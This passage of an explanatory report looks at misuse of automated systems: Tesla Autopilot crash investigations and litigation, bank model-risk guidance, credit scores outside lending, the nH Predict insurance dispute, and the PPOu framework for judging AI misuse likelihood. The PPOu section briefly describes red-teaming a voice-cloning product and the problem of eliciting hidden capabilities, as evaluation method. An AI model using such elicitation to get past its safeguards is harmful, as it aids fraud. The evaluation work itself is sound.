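NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect. The car's automatic emergency braking had not reacted to the truck, but Tesla had designed it to prevent rear-end collisions. None of the dozen manufacturers that NHTSA asked had designed theirs to brake for crossing traffic. NHTSA also ordered Tesla to explain what kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had thought of drivers who stop paying attention, fall asleep or use the system on the wrong roads. They had tested and built in countermeasures, and NHTSA concluded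 that these appeared to deal with any unreasonable risk.

Two details in the same report make that conclusion seem generous. The warnings took 30 seconds to progress from the first visual alert to slowing the car, so they could do little about a driver who looked away for the seven seconds in which the truck was visible. NHTSA called distractions longer than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable". It also said designers should consider restricting a system on unsuitable roads, and accepted that Autopilot had no such restriction. However, the agency added that closing the case did not mean it had found that no defect existed.

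### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

A later investigation covered about two million Teslas and ended on 25 April 2024 with a very different result. NHTSA's analysts examined 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. They set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

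| What happened | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe | 211 | 45% |
| The car left the road after the driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 | 24% |
| The car left the road where grip was poor, for example on a wet surface | 145 | 31% |

Only the first group fits the popular picture of a driver who has stopped watching the road. In the second group, the drivers' own movements had switched Autosteer off, and they may have believed the car was still steering. Engineers call this mode confusion, and medical device standards would probably class it as a use error, which the manufacturer has to design for. The third group includes out-of-scope use, since NHTSA found drivers using the system on slippery roads against Tesla's recommendations.

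Foreseeable misuse of Autopilot played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA traced the problem to Autopilot's checks on drivers, which were too weak for how much control the system had over the car and what it allowed drivers to do. Weak checks do less harm in a car that only holds its speed, because the driver still has to steer and therefore watch the road. A system that does more of the driving needs stronger checks.

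In 2017, NHTSA checked whether the parts worked as designed and whether Tesla had considered misuse, and concluded that both were true. By 2024 it had hundreds of crashes to examine, so it could check whether the controls kept drivers attentive on real roads. An evaluator who checks only the developer's list of misuses and countermeasures, as NHTSA largely did in its first investigation, may approve controls that don't work.

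Tesla had already filed a recall, number 23V838, in December 2023, covering every model with any version of Autopilot. In the filing, Tesla accepted that the controls might be insufficient to prevent driver misuse. The remedy, a software update, was meant to make the warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion. On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, to assess whether the update worked. It did so partly because cars that already had the update had crashed, and because owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The drivers most likely to misuse Autopilot may also be the most likely to decline or reverse that part.

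### How engineers derive misuse scenarios

Car makers have a standard, ISO 21448 (2022), for finding such problems before anyone crashes. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which means hazards that arise even though no part has broken. For example, a camera may fail to recognise an unusual truck, or a driver may misuse a system that is working normally. Broken parts and software faults come under a different standard, ISO 26262.

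ISO 21448 distinguishes direct from indirect misuse. Direct misuse can cause the car to behave dangerously, for example when a driver switches on a highway system in a city. Indirect misuse doesn't change how the car behaves but makes it less likely that anyone will correct a mistake, for example when the driver is reading messages. Engineers need to look for both, since a test of the car alone might reveal direct misuse but would never reveal indirect misuse.

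To derive scenarios, they can follow a person through the steps of using the system: noticing something, judging it and acting on it. At each step they apply guide words for how the person might go wrong, such as "does not notice", "misjudges", "slips" or "does it on purpose". They combine each answer with a road situation and work out what the car would do. For a Level 2 system, the results might look like this:

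| How the driver goes wrong | Scenario | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Does not notice | Nudges the wheel on a bend and doesn't realise that the steering assistance has switched off | The car leaves the road |
| Misjudges | Trusts the system to cope with a wet road | The car slides off |
| Slips | Presses the accelerator instead of the brake | The car speeds up, overriding the system |
| Does it on purpose | Reads messages because the car has kept its lane for an hour | The car hits a stationary truck |

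If a scenario leads to a hazard, the engineers change the design and then test the change. For example, they might add a louder signal when the steering assistance switches off. For indirect misuse, they have to test the change with ordinary drivers, because a test driver who knows the trial's purpose will probably keep watching the road.

Three of these four scenarios match the three groups of crashes that NHTSA found, but it was possible to think of them without crash data. Tesla's engineers had considered similar scenarios before 2017. It is harder to estimate how many drivers will behave this way and to find out whether a control changes that. The standard also leaves out "feature abuse", meaning deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use. A manufacturer could classify putting an orange in the steering wheel as feature abuse, even though it was easy to foresee because owners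 shared such tricks.

### "The driver was warned"

Tesla's main defence is that drivers knew their duty. By 2017, drivers had to accept a user agreement before first using Autosteer, and each time they turned it on, the car reminded them to keep both hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. According to Reuters, Tesla has said that its systems require fully attentive drivers and do not make the car autonomous. This defence has some merit, because NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have had time to react in all 211 of the frontal collisions.

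NHTSA had answered part of this defence in 2017, in two footnotes to the report that found no defect. In one, it cites a 1975 court decision for the rule that a risk from reasonably foreseeable abuse by owners can count as a safety defect. In the other, it accepts that drivers should read the manual but points out that they don't always, and says manufacturers must therefore "design with the inattentive driver in mind". A company's other statements to customers can also weaken its warnings. The article from Marquette describes a 2016 Tesla video that told viewers the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and the car was driving itself.

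### Crashes per mile

The other defence is that a count of crashes means little without the number of miles people drove with the system on. NHTSA's 2024 summary gives no mileage, so the 467 crashes cannot show whether driving with Autopilot is more or less dangerous than driving without it. If Autopilot prevents more crashes than its misuse causes, more people would die if a regulator discouraged its use.

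Dividing crashes by miles driven helps only if the miles are comparable. NHTSA reported in 2017 that the rate of crashes with airbag deployment fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer. But the agency counted all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, and only about a third of the cars had been driven before installation. The research firm Quality Control Systems obtained the data and reported in 2019 that mileage figures were missing for most of the cars, which makes the drop doubtful.

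Even complete mileage can mislead, because drivers use these systems mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. In this invented example, the system makes driving 20% more dangerous on both kinds of road:

| | Driver alone | Driver with system |
|---|---|---|
| Highway crashes per 100 million miles | 10 | 12 |
| City crashes per 100 million miles | 30 | 36 |
| Share of miles on highways | 30% | 90% |
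| Crashes per 100 million miles on all roads | 24 | 14.4 |

The system appears to cut crashes by 40% overall, but only because people use it where driving is already safer. A fair comparison would need the same kinds of road, weather, car and driver with and without the system.

The lack of mileage data is less of a problem for NHTSA's finding about usage controls, because a system can prevent many crashes and still cause some that a better control would have avoided. But regulators need mileage to judge how large the problem is and whether an update such as the one in recall 23V838 has reduced it.

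### The Benavides verdict

A jury weighed the fault of both the driver and Tesla in a case over an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A man was driving home in a Model S on a two-lane road, using Autopilot, which Tesla had not designed for that road. He had pressed the accelerator to go faster than the 45 mph limit. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

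The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on such roads and done more to keep drivers attentive. The car's records supported their argument, showing that the driver had received 23 strikeouts in the three months he had owned it, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. Each strikeout locked him out of Autopilot only until he put the car in park and back into drive. One of the plaintiffs' experts testified that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla argued that this was too speculative, but the court let the jury decide.

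In August 2025, the jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette University Law School reports. It ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025), and maintains that its technology had nothing to do with the crash. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026.

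Tesla has appealed, with support from business groups. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the driver overrode the system by accelerating, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It says the features the plaintiffs wanted were not customary then, and that one of them, automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane, could make cars brake for threats that don't exist. It also warns that the plaintiffs demanded these features only because the car had Autopilot, so a manufacturer could reduce its liability by offering no driver assistance, even if that assistance saves lives.

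The argument about incentives is serious, but the one about custom is weaker, because General Motors had been selling a system with both a driver camera and a map restriction since 2017, though at first in only one Cadillac model. The argument about the accelerator doesn't settle the matter. With his foot on the pedal, the driver was overriding the car's automatic speed control, so Autopilot could hardly be expected to stop for the sign. But he might not have bent down to look for his phone if he had also had to steer. The case for Tesla's share of the blame depends largely on what he would have done, which nobody can prove.

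The size of the punitive award may be easier to challenge. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. The trial judge applied this limit to the plaintiffs' full losses of $129 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants it applied only to Tesla's one-third share, which would allow about $128 million in punitive damages. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive award. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the Chamber.

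### Full Self-Driving in 2026

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes. It is still Level 2, so the driver has the same duty to supervise.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of how FSD performs when its cameras' view is poor. In March 2026 it upgraded this to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall. By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* puts the number of cars under investigation at about 3.2 million. NHTSA (2026) is examining whether the system detects that its view has deteriorated and alerts the driver in time to respond. An attentive driver can see fog but can't easily tell that sun glare has blinded a camera, so even good supervision depends partly on the car's warnings. NHTSA was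 still gathering evidence on 2 July, when it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

A separate NHTSA investigation concerns traffic violations. In October 2025, the agency was reviewing 58 reports of FSD running red lights, changing lanes into oncoming traffic and breaking other rules, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆"完全自动驾驶"特斯拉汽车* (2025). The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Running a red light is an error by the system, but the driver is supposed to catch it, so investigators have to examine both the system and the driver.

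Knowing only that a system was on can be misleading, as a crash in Katy, Texas, shows. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Her family said the driver had told police that he had engaged Autopilot. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, according to the local news site Covering Katy. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, recovered the car's data. Its report *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms that he had engaged FSD, but he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. These preliminary findings support Tesla's account, and on this evidence the crash is not a case of over-reliance. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the pedal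 data do not show whether he pressed the accelerator deliberately or by mistake.

Police accounts can mislead in the opposite direction. In August 2026, a Model Y crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man in an oncoming SUV. Police said the driver had lost control, but Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, found that Tesla's report to NHTSA listed driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". Manufacturers must report a fatal crash if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so these reports can include crashes in which the driver had overridden the system. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified further cases in November, but the public versions of the reports are redacted. An outside evaluator would need to see the driver's pedal and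 steering inputs and the car's warnings to tell a crash like the one in Katy from one in which the driver had stopped watching.

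## Sound models used for the wrong decision in banking and insurance

An organisation can misuse a model thousands of times a day, even when every employee follows the rules, if it has assigned the model the wrong decision. One example is the lender that bought a score to target advertisements and then used it to approve loans. US bank supervisors have warned about this kind of mistake for at least fifteen years.

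### Two sources of model risk

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, to value what they own and to estimate how much they could lose. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, defined model risk as the potential harm from basing decisions on "incorrect or misused model outputs and reports". According to the guidance, this risk arises mainly because a model has fundamental errors and produces inaccurate results, or because people use it inappropriately or misunderstand its limitations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve.

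In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text no longer lists the two causes side by side, but it still states that even a fundamentally sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

The new definition limits model risk to the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, whereas the 2011 text referred to adverse consequences in general. Both versions are written mainly from the bank's perspective. A family wrongly refused a mortgage suffers serious harm, but under the new definition that harm counts as model risk only if it also costs the bank money, for example through a lawsuit. An evaluator concerned about harm to customers has to account for it separately.

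### How the 2026 scheme works

Under SR 26-2, a model's inherent risk comes from its assumptions, complexity, input quality and data limitations. Its materiality depends on exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the model's output, which a bank can measure by the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for and how important that use is. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier. The overall model risk is the inherent risk considered in light of materiality, but the agencies give no formula for combining them.

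Applied to the lender's advertising score, with invented amounts, the scheme gives this result:

| | Choosing who gets an advertisement | Deciding who gets a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | The model predicts responses from data on responses | The lender now also assumes that a response indicates ability to repay |
| Exposure | A $50,000 mailing | $200 million in loans |
| Purpose | Marketing | Managing credit risk |
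| Materiality | Low | High |

The software is the same in both columns. While the lender uses the score only for advertising, it can reasonably treat the model as immaterial. SR 26-2 suggests little more for such a model than keeping track of it, monitoring its performance and watching for conditions that would make its use material. This light treatment is safe only if somebody notices when the use changes. If a lending manager adopts the score without telling the staff who keep the model inventory, the lender starts deciding who gets credit with a model that nobody has examined closely.

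The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies now describe sound practice for extending a model beyond its original scope as "considering additional analysis" of the new use and its limitations, and reviewing the existing controls. In 2011, the agencies called it essential to verify that any such extension was valid. The new wording is weaker because a bank can consider an analysis and decide against doing it.

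The analysis also has to measure the outcome that matters for the new decision. Suppose 8% of customers with high scores respond to an advertisement for loans, compared with 2% of those with low scores. The score predicts responses well, but people who are short of money may be especially likely to respond. The lender checks its old loans and finds that 12% of the high scorers defaulted, compared with 4% of the low scorers. If it approved the high scorers, it would be choosing the group that defaults three times as often. Repeating the original test would show only that the score still predicts responses. To find the problem, the lender has to compare scores with repayment.

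### Effective challenge and JPMorgan's risk model

Someone must also be able to tell the lending manager to stop using the score. The agencies call this "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get the bank to change a model or the way it is used. In 2011 they wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. SR 26-2 calls for expertise, independence, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. An analyst whose bonus grows with the number of loans may have the expertise but isn't independent, and an outside consultant has no influence if managers can leave the report unread.

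JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion in 2012 after this kind of challenge failed. Its Chief Investment Office held huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. The bank controlled its risk partly by limiting value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose on a bad day. In January 2012 the office's positions helped push the whole bank over its limit. At the end of the month the office switched to a new model, which cut its reported value-at-risk by about half and ended the breach.

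JPMorgan's internal task force reported in January 2013 that staff ran the new model through spreadsheets, copying and pasting the data by hand, and that one formula contained a plain error. It divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, although the modeller had intended to divide by their average. The sum is twice the average, so the formula halved every change. A rise from 100 to 110, which should have counted as 9.5%, counted as 4.8%.

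This is mainly a case of a faulty model, but the way managers treated it made the fault more dangerous. They wanted the new model approved while the bank was over its limit. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried under this pressure and may have overlooked flaws. SR 11-7 had been in place since April 2011. A US Senate subcommittee reported in March 2013 that the office had breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The bank admitted the spreadsheet error. How much of the loss it caused is a matter of judgement, because managers who ignored so many other warnings might have ignored a correct value-at-risk too.

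### Limits of the guidance and the gap for generative AI

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for disregarding it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and for smaller banks only if they depend unusually heavily on models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, also withdrew the regulator's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

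The guidance covers ordinary statistical models and older kinds of AI. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and images, and agentic AI, which can take actions such as making a payment, on the grounds that both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

Two opinion pieces in American Banker disagree about this exclusion. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends it, arguing that the technology changes too quickly for any fixed framework and that banks' other duties still apply. It adds that supervisors have begun to recognise the risk of not using models. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now sort out many concerns for themselves, especially about agents. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general also want Congress to tighten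 the rules, the opposite of the direction the banking agencies have taken.

The rapid pace of change is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, which may be out of date within a year, but a much weaker reason to leave exposure and purpose out of the guidance. A bank that uses a language model to summarise loan applications needs to know how many loans depend on the summaries and whether anyone checks them, whichever version of the model it uses. The agencies partly concede this in a footnote, where they tell banks to use their own risk management practices to determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover.

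The OCC has since filled part of the gap with a framework, published on 4 November 2026, for examining banks' use of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. OCC (2026) describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems. Examiners may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much power to act the bank has given the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. SR 26-2 would not count such an agent as a model if it only follows fixed rules.

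The framework also addresses misuse. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, a bank may record before deployment what a system is and is not designed to do, who may use it, which actions it can take and when a person must review them. Such a record would make the lender's reuse of its advertising score easy to spot, but banks don't have to keep one. The framework is a resource for examiners and creates no new expectations for banks, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

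In April the agencies promised a public request for information on banks' use of AI, and in July they were still planning it, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use. By June, examiners had begun to ask about AI during routine visits, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

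The EU's AI Act focuses on the loan applicant. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud, and the resulting duties will apply to small lenders as well as large ones. It gives the same classification to systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

### Credit histories outside lending

Insurers and employers have both used credit histories for decisions unrelated to loans, but the evidence for these two uses is very different. US car insurers commonly use scores that draw on a customer's credit history to predict insurance claims. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, found in 2007 that these scores predicted how many claims drivers made and how much the claims cost, so insurers had evidence that credit data worked for this new purpose. The commission also found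 that Black and Hispanic customers were heavily overrepresented among those with the lowest scores. Better predictions cannot resolve the dispute over whether it is fair to charge people more because of these scores.

Employers had less evidence for using credit reports. In 2010 an official of TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus, told legislators in Oregon that the company had no research showing a statistical link between people's credit reports and their job performance or likelihood of committing fraud. Employers were buying the reports anyway. Their mistake was to reject applicants on evidence that nobody had tested for hiring decisions, even though the reports may have been accurate in every detail and a link may still exist.

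### A forecast of how long patients stay

The best-documented current dispute over such misuse concerns nH Predict, a tool for planning patients' care after they leave hospital. Many older Americans then recover in a skilled nursing facility with help from nurses and therapists. If they belong to a Medicare Advantage plan, a private insurer runs their public health insurance and decides how long to pay for the stay. UnitedHealthcare has had a company called naviHealth manage this care since July 2019, and UnitedHealthcare's parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020.

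According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), nH Predict uses past experience to forecast how long a patient will stay, how much they will improve, how much therapy they will have and what help they will need afterwards. These forecasts are useful for a nurse who has to arrange home care or order safety equipment before the patient leaves.

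The same forecast would be a bad rule for ending payment, even if it were excellent. Suppose the tool estimates 20 days for each of 100 similar patients, and exactly half of them need longer. The tool has estimated the median perfectly, but an insurer that stopped paying on day 20 would cut off 50 people too early. Medicare pays for such a stay if, among other conditions, the patient needs daily skilled care that in practice only a facility can provide. Someone has to assess the patient to find that out. An insurer that always stopped at the forecast could also make the tool look more accurate than it is, because more patients would leave on day 20 and the next version would be trained on their records.

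Former patients and the families of patients who died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. The company denies this. It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve a stay but not refuse one, and that any case that might end in a refusal goes to one of about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on the tool.

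Even if all of this is true, the forecast could affect who loses coverage. UnitedHealth Group accepts that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule checks on whether a patient still qualifies, though it adds that they remain responsible for the schedule and use their clinical judgement. At each check, the coordinator either extends the stay or refers the case to a doctor. A patient with a short forecast may therefore be checked earlier than one with a long forecast. To find out whether this matters, an evaluator would need to know how many cases each doctor decides in a day, and how often the doctors let patients stay well beyond the forecast.

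The evidence for misuse so far concerns the company's targets and its refusals. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health news site STAT, which claimed that internal documents showed managers telling staff to aim to keep stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, that is about five hours, which would leave almost no room for clinical judgement if managers applied the goal to each patient. If they applied it to the average over many patients, a coordinator could extend one patient's stay when another left early, but would still be under pressure to match the tool.

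The second piece of evidence is a Senate investigation from October 2024. According to Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins's *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), the investigation confirmed that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This rise doesn't isolate the tool's effect, because naviHealth took over managing the care at the same time, and new staff with stricter instructions could have denied more claims without any algorithm.

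A third figure is weak evidence about the model. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, responds to viral posts about an AI with a "90% error rate". The number comes from the complaint, which alleges that more than 90% of appeals against refusals succeeded. If an insurer refuses 1,000 patients, ten appeal and nine win, the success rate is 90%, but nobody has checked the other 990 refusals. The figure also doesn't measure the accuracy of the tool's forecasts, which could be close to the truth even if every refusal was wrong. A success rate that high would still be a strong reason to investigate how the insurer makes its decisions.

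The lawsuit may never establish how accurate nH Predict is. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue, and these depend on whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care, and of any savings it expected from buying naviHealth. It does not have to disclose the tool's source code or data.

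That is a reasonable choice for a case about a broken promise, because targets and pay are better evidence of how staff used the forecast than the code. An evaluator trying to separate the harm caused by bad forecasts from the harm caused by misuse would also need the data. Elkins deferred the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage, so the central allegation remains unproved. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected customers, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

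## Deliberate misuse and how likely it is

The lender that approved loans with an advertising score made a mistake and would probably have stopped if someone had pointed it out. A fraudster intends the harm, which makes him much harder to predict than a hurried nurse, whose behaviour last month is a fair guide to her behaviour next month.

A fraudster can reword a request that an AI system refuses, or try another kind of scam if a bank blocks the first. He hides what he does, so investigators may see only the clumsier cases. A nurse has to use the triage software her hospital bought, but a fraudster chooses his own tools and will use AI only if it serves him better than a telephone, a search engine or an accomplice. An evaluator therefore has to find out both whether a system could help him and whether he would use it.

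### The PPOu framework

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts evidence on the likelihood of misuse into three stages: plausibility (can the system do the harmful task at all?), performance (how well?) and observed use (do people use it for this in practice?). The framework covers only likelihood. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Goldstein worked, explains in its summary that the severity of the harm needs a separate assessment.

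Evaluators first have to name a system and a misuse. They can ask experts, study past incidents or work through published lists of risks, but the framework can't reduce uncertainty about a misuse nobody has thought of. In the example here, the system is a product that imitates a person's voice from a recording. The misuse is fraud against bank customers, in which a caller pretends to be a relative or a bank employee and asks them to transfer money.

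### Plausibility

Evaluators usually test plausibility by red-teaming, which means asking people to act as adversaries and try to make the system do the harmful task. For the voice product, a tester could imitate a consenting colleague and see whether the colleague's friends recognise the voice. Another could check whether the product stops people from copying a voice without permission. At this stage, one success is enough to show that the misuse is plausible. Goldstein and Sastry would also count a near miss if further training or better tools could plausibly close the gap.

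Developers can do this testing quickly and before release. Their own employees know the system best, but they may know little about fraud and have a reason to play down problems that would delay a launch. Outside specialists may have to sign agreements that discourage them from speaking publicly. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that an independent body could organise the testing instead.

A failed attempt is weak evidence that a system is safe, because the testers may not have found the right approach. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem and cite research in which a model did better when the request began with "Take a deep breath". Testers can reduce the doubt by training the model for the harmful task. If it still fails, it is unlikely to succeed without that training. A successful attempt doesn't prove that misuse is likely. If the voice product produces one convincing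 recording in fifty tries, the fraud is plausible, but a criminal may find the product too unreliable to use.

### Performance

At the second stage, evaluators measure quality, reliability, cost and ease of use. Benchmarks are the cheapest method. Experiments with people are more informative, and some take place outside the lab. Goldstein and Sastry describe one in which researchers sent 7,132 US state legislators letters, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators' offices answered the model's letters only slightly less often than the human-written ones, which suggests that someone could use AI to fake public opinion.

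For voice cloning, researchers could join a bank's existing fraud training and compare how staff respond to a cloned voice and to an ordinary impersonator. This would be much better evidence than listeners' ratings of how natural the voice sounds. But staff at work may be more suspicious than a customer who thinks her son is in trouble, and researchers cannot ethically defraud real customers. They also cannot watch criminals use the product without giving it to them. Criminals may also have a version without the safeguards, so Goldstein and Sastry recommend testing several versions.

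Evaluations of performance also have to compare the AI system with other tools. A 2023 study reported that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. Policymakers and journalists took notice, and many readers saw the study as evidence of danger. It was evidence only that misuse was plausible, because it had not tested whether the students could have found the same information with Google.

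### Observed use

Direct evidence of misuse comes from companies that monitor their customers' accounts, from journalists and police, and from databases of incidents. Goldstein and Sastry want evaluators to record exactly what people used the system for, who they were and how often they did it. Expectations about all three can be wrong. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that the Soviet Union would break into American networks if the source code for encryption became public. The threat turned out to be criminals using encryption to hide what they were doing.

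The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where victims report online crime, is the main official source of data on AI-related fraud in the United States. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion (IC3, 2026). Its annual report included a section on AI for the first time. According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, that section covers 22,364 complaints and losses of nearly $893 million, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

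These figures reveal little about voice cloning against bank customers. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists voice clones among the tools the FBI describes, along with fake profiles, identity documents and videos. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of the AI losses to investment scams, which leaves about $261 million for every other kind of fraud. The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams make up most of the AI total and often involve large sums, so this difference doesn't show that AI doubles a fraudster's takings.

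PPC Land says the AI total comes from complaints that refer to AI. A victim who never realises that a voice was artificial won't mention it, while another may blame AI for a call made by a skilled human mimic. The FBI says the total may be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls it "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right for losses to fraud involving AI, since many victims of online crime never report it. But the total may overstate the losses that AI has *caused*, because some of these victims would have lost their money to a scam without AI.

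Low figures would not be reassuring either, because undetected cases may differ from detected ones, and criminals who ignored one version of a product may adopt the next.

### Marginal risk

The losses that would not have happened without AI are closer to what researchers call marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds to what people could already do with other available means. Suppose a gang has time for only one kind of scam each month. With invented figures, its choices look like this:

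| | Ordinary calls | Fake bank messages | Calls with cloned voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of people who pay | 1% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Average loss | $5,000 | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| Total loss | $50,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |

If the gang chooses cloned voices and every victim mentions AI, the complaint figures will show $100,000 in AI-related losses. That is twice the loss from ordinary calls. But without voice cloning the gang would have sent fake messages, so cloning added only $20,000. If the gang could run the new scam in addition to the old one, cloning would add the full $100,000. An evaluator can't determine which figure is right by testing the voice product, because the answer depends on what the gang would otherwise do.

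*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, centred on marginal risk, for assessing open models, which are general-purpose models that anyone can download. An evaluator first describes the threat and the likely attackers, then the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The evaluator next presents the evidence that the models add to the risk, estimates how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

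Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. A study of targeted phishing, for instance, did not address existing defences or marginal risk. The exception, a study of voice-cloning scams, covered every step at least in part. An incomplete study may still be sound, but it can't show by itself that open models have made society less safe.

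The method can give very different results for different kinds of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues found clear harm from open models that create sexual images of real people without their consent, because the models let people with no special skill target a particular person. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. They made that second judgement in March 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, so evaluators have to repeat the analysis as models improve.

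The US government has drafted guidelines that use the same idea. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also called AI 800-1, is voluntary guidance, mainly for companies that develop general-purpose models. It applies to the "additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which announced in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that this second draft emphasized marginal risk more than the first. Public comment closed on 15 March 2025, and NIST (2026) still listed the document among its current drafts on 2 March 2026.

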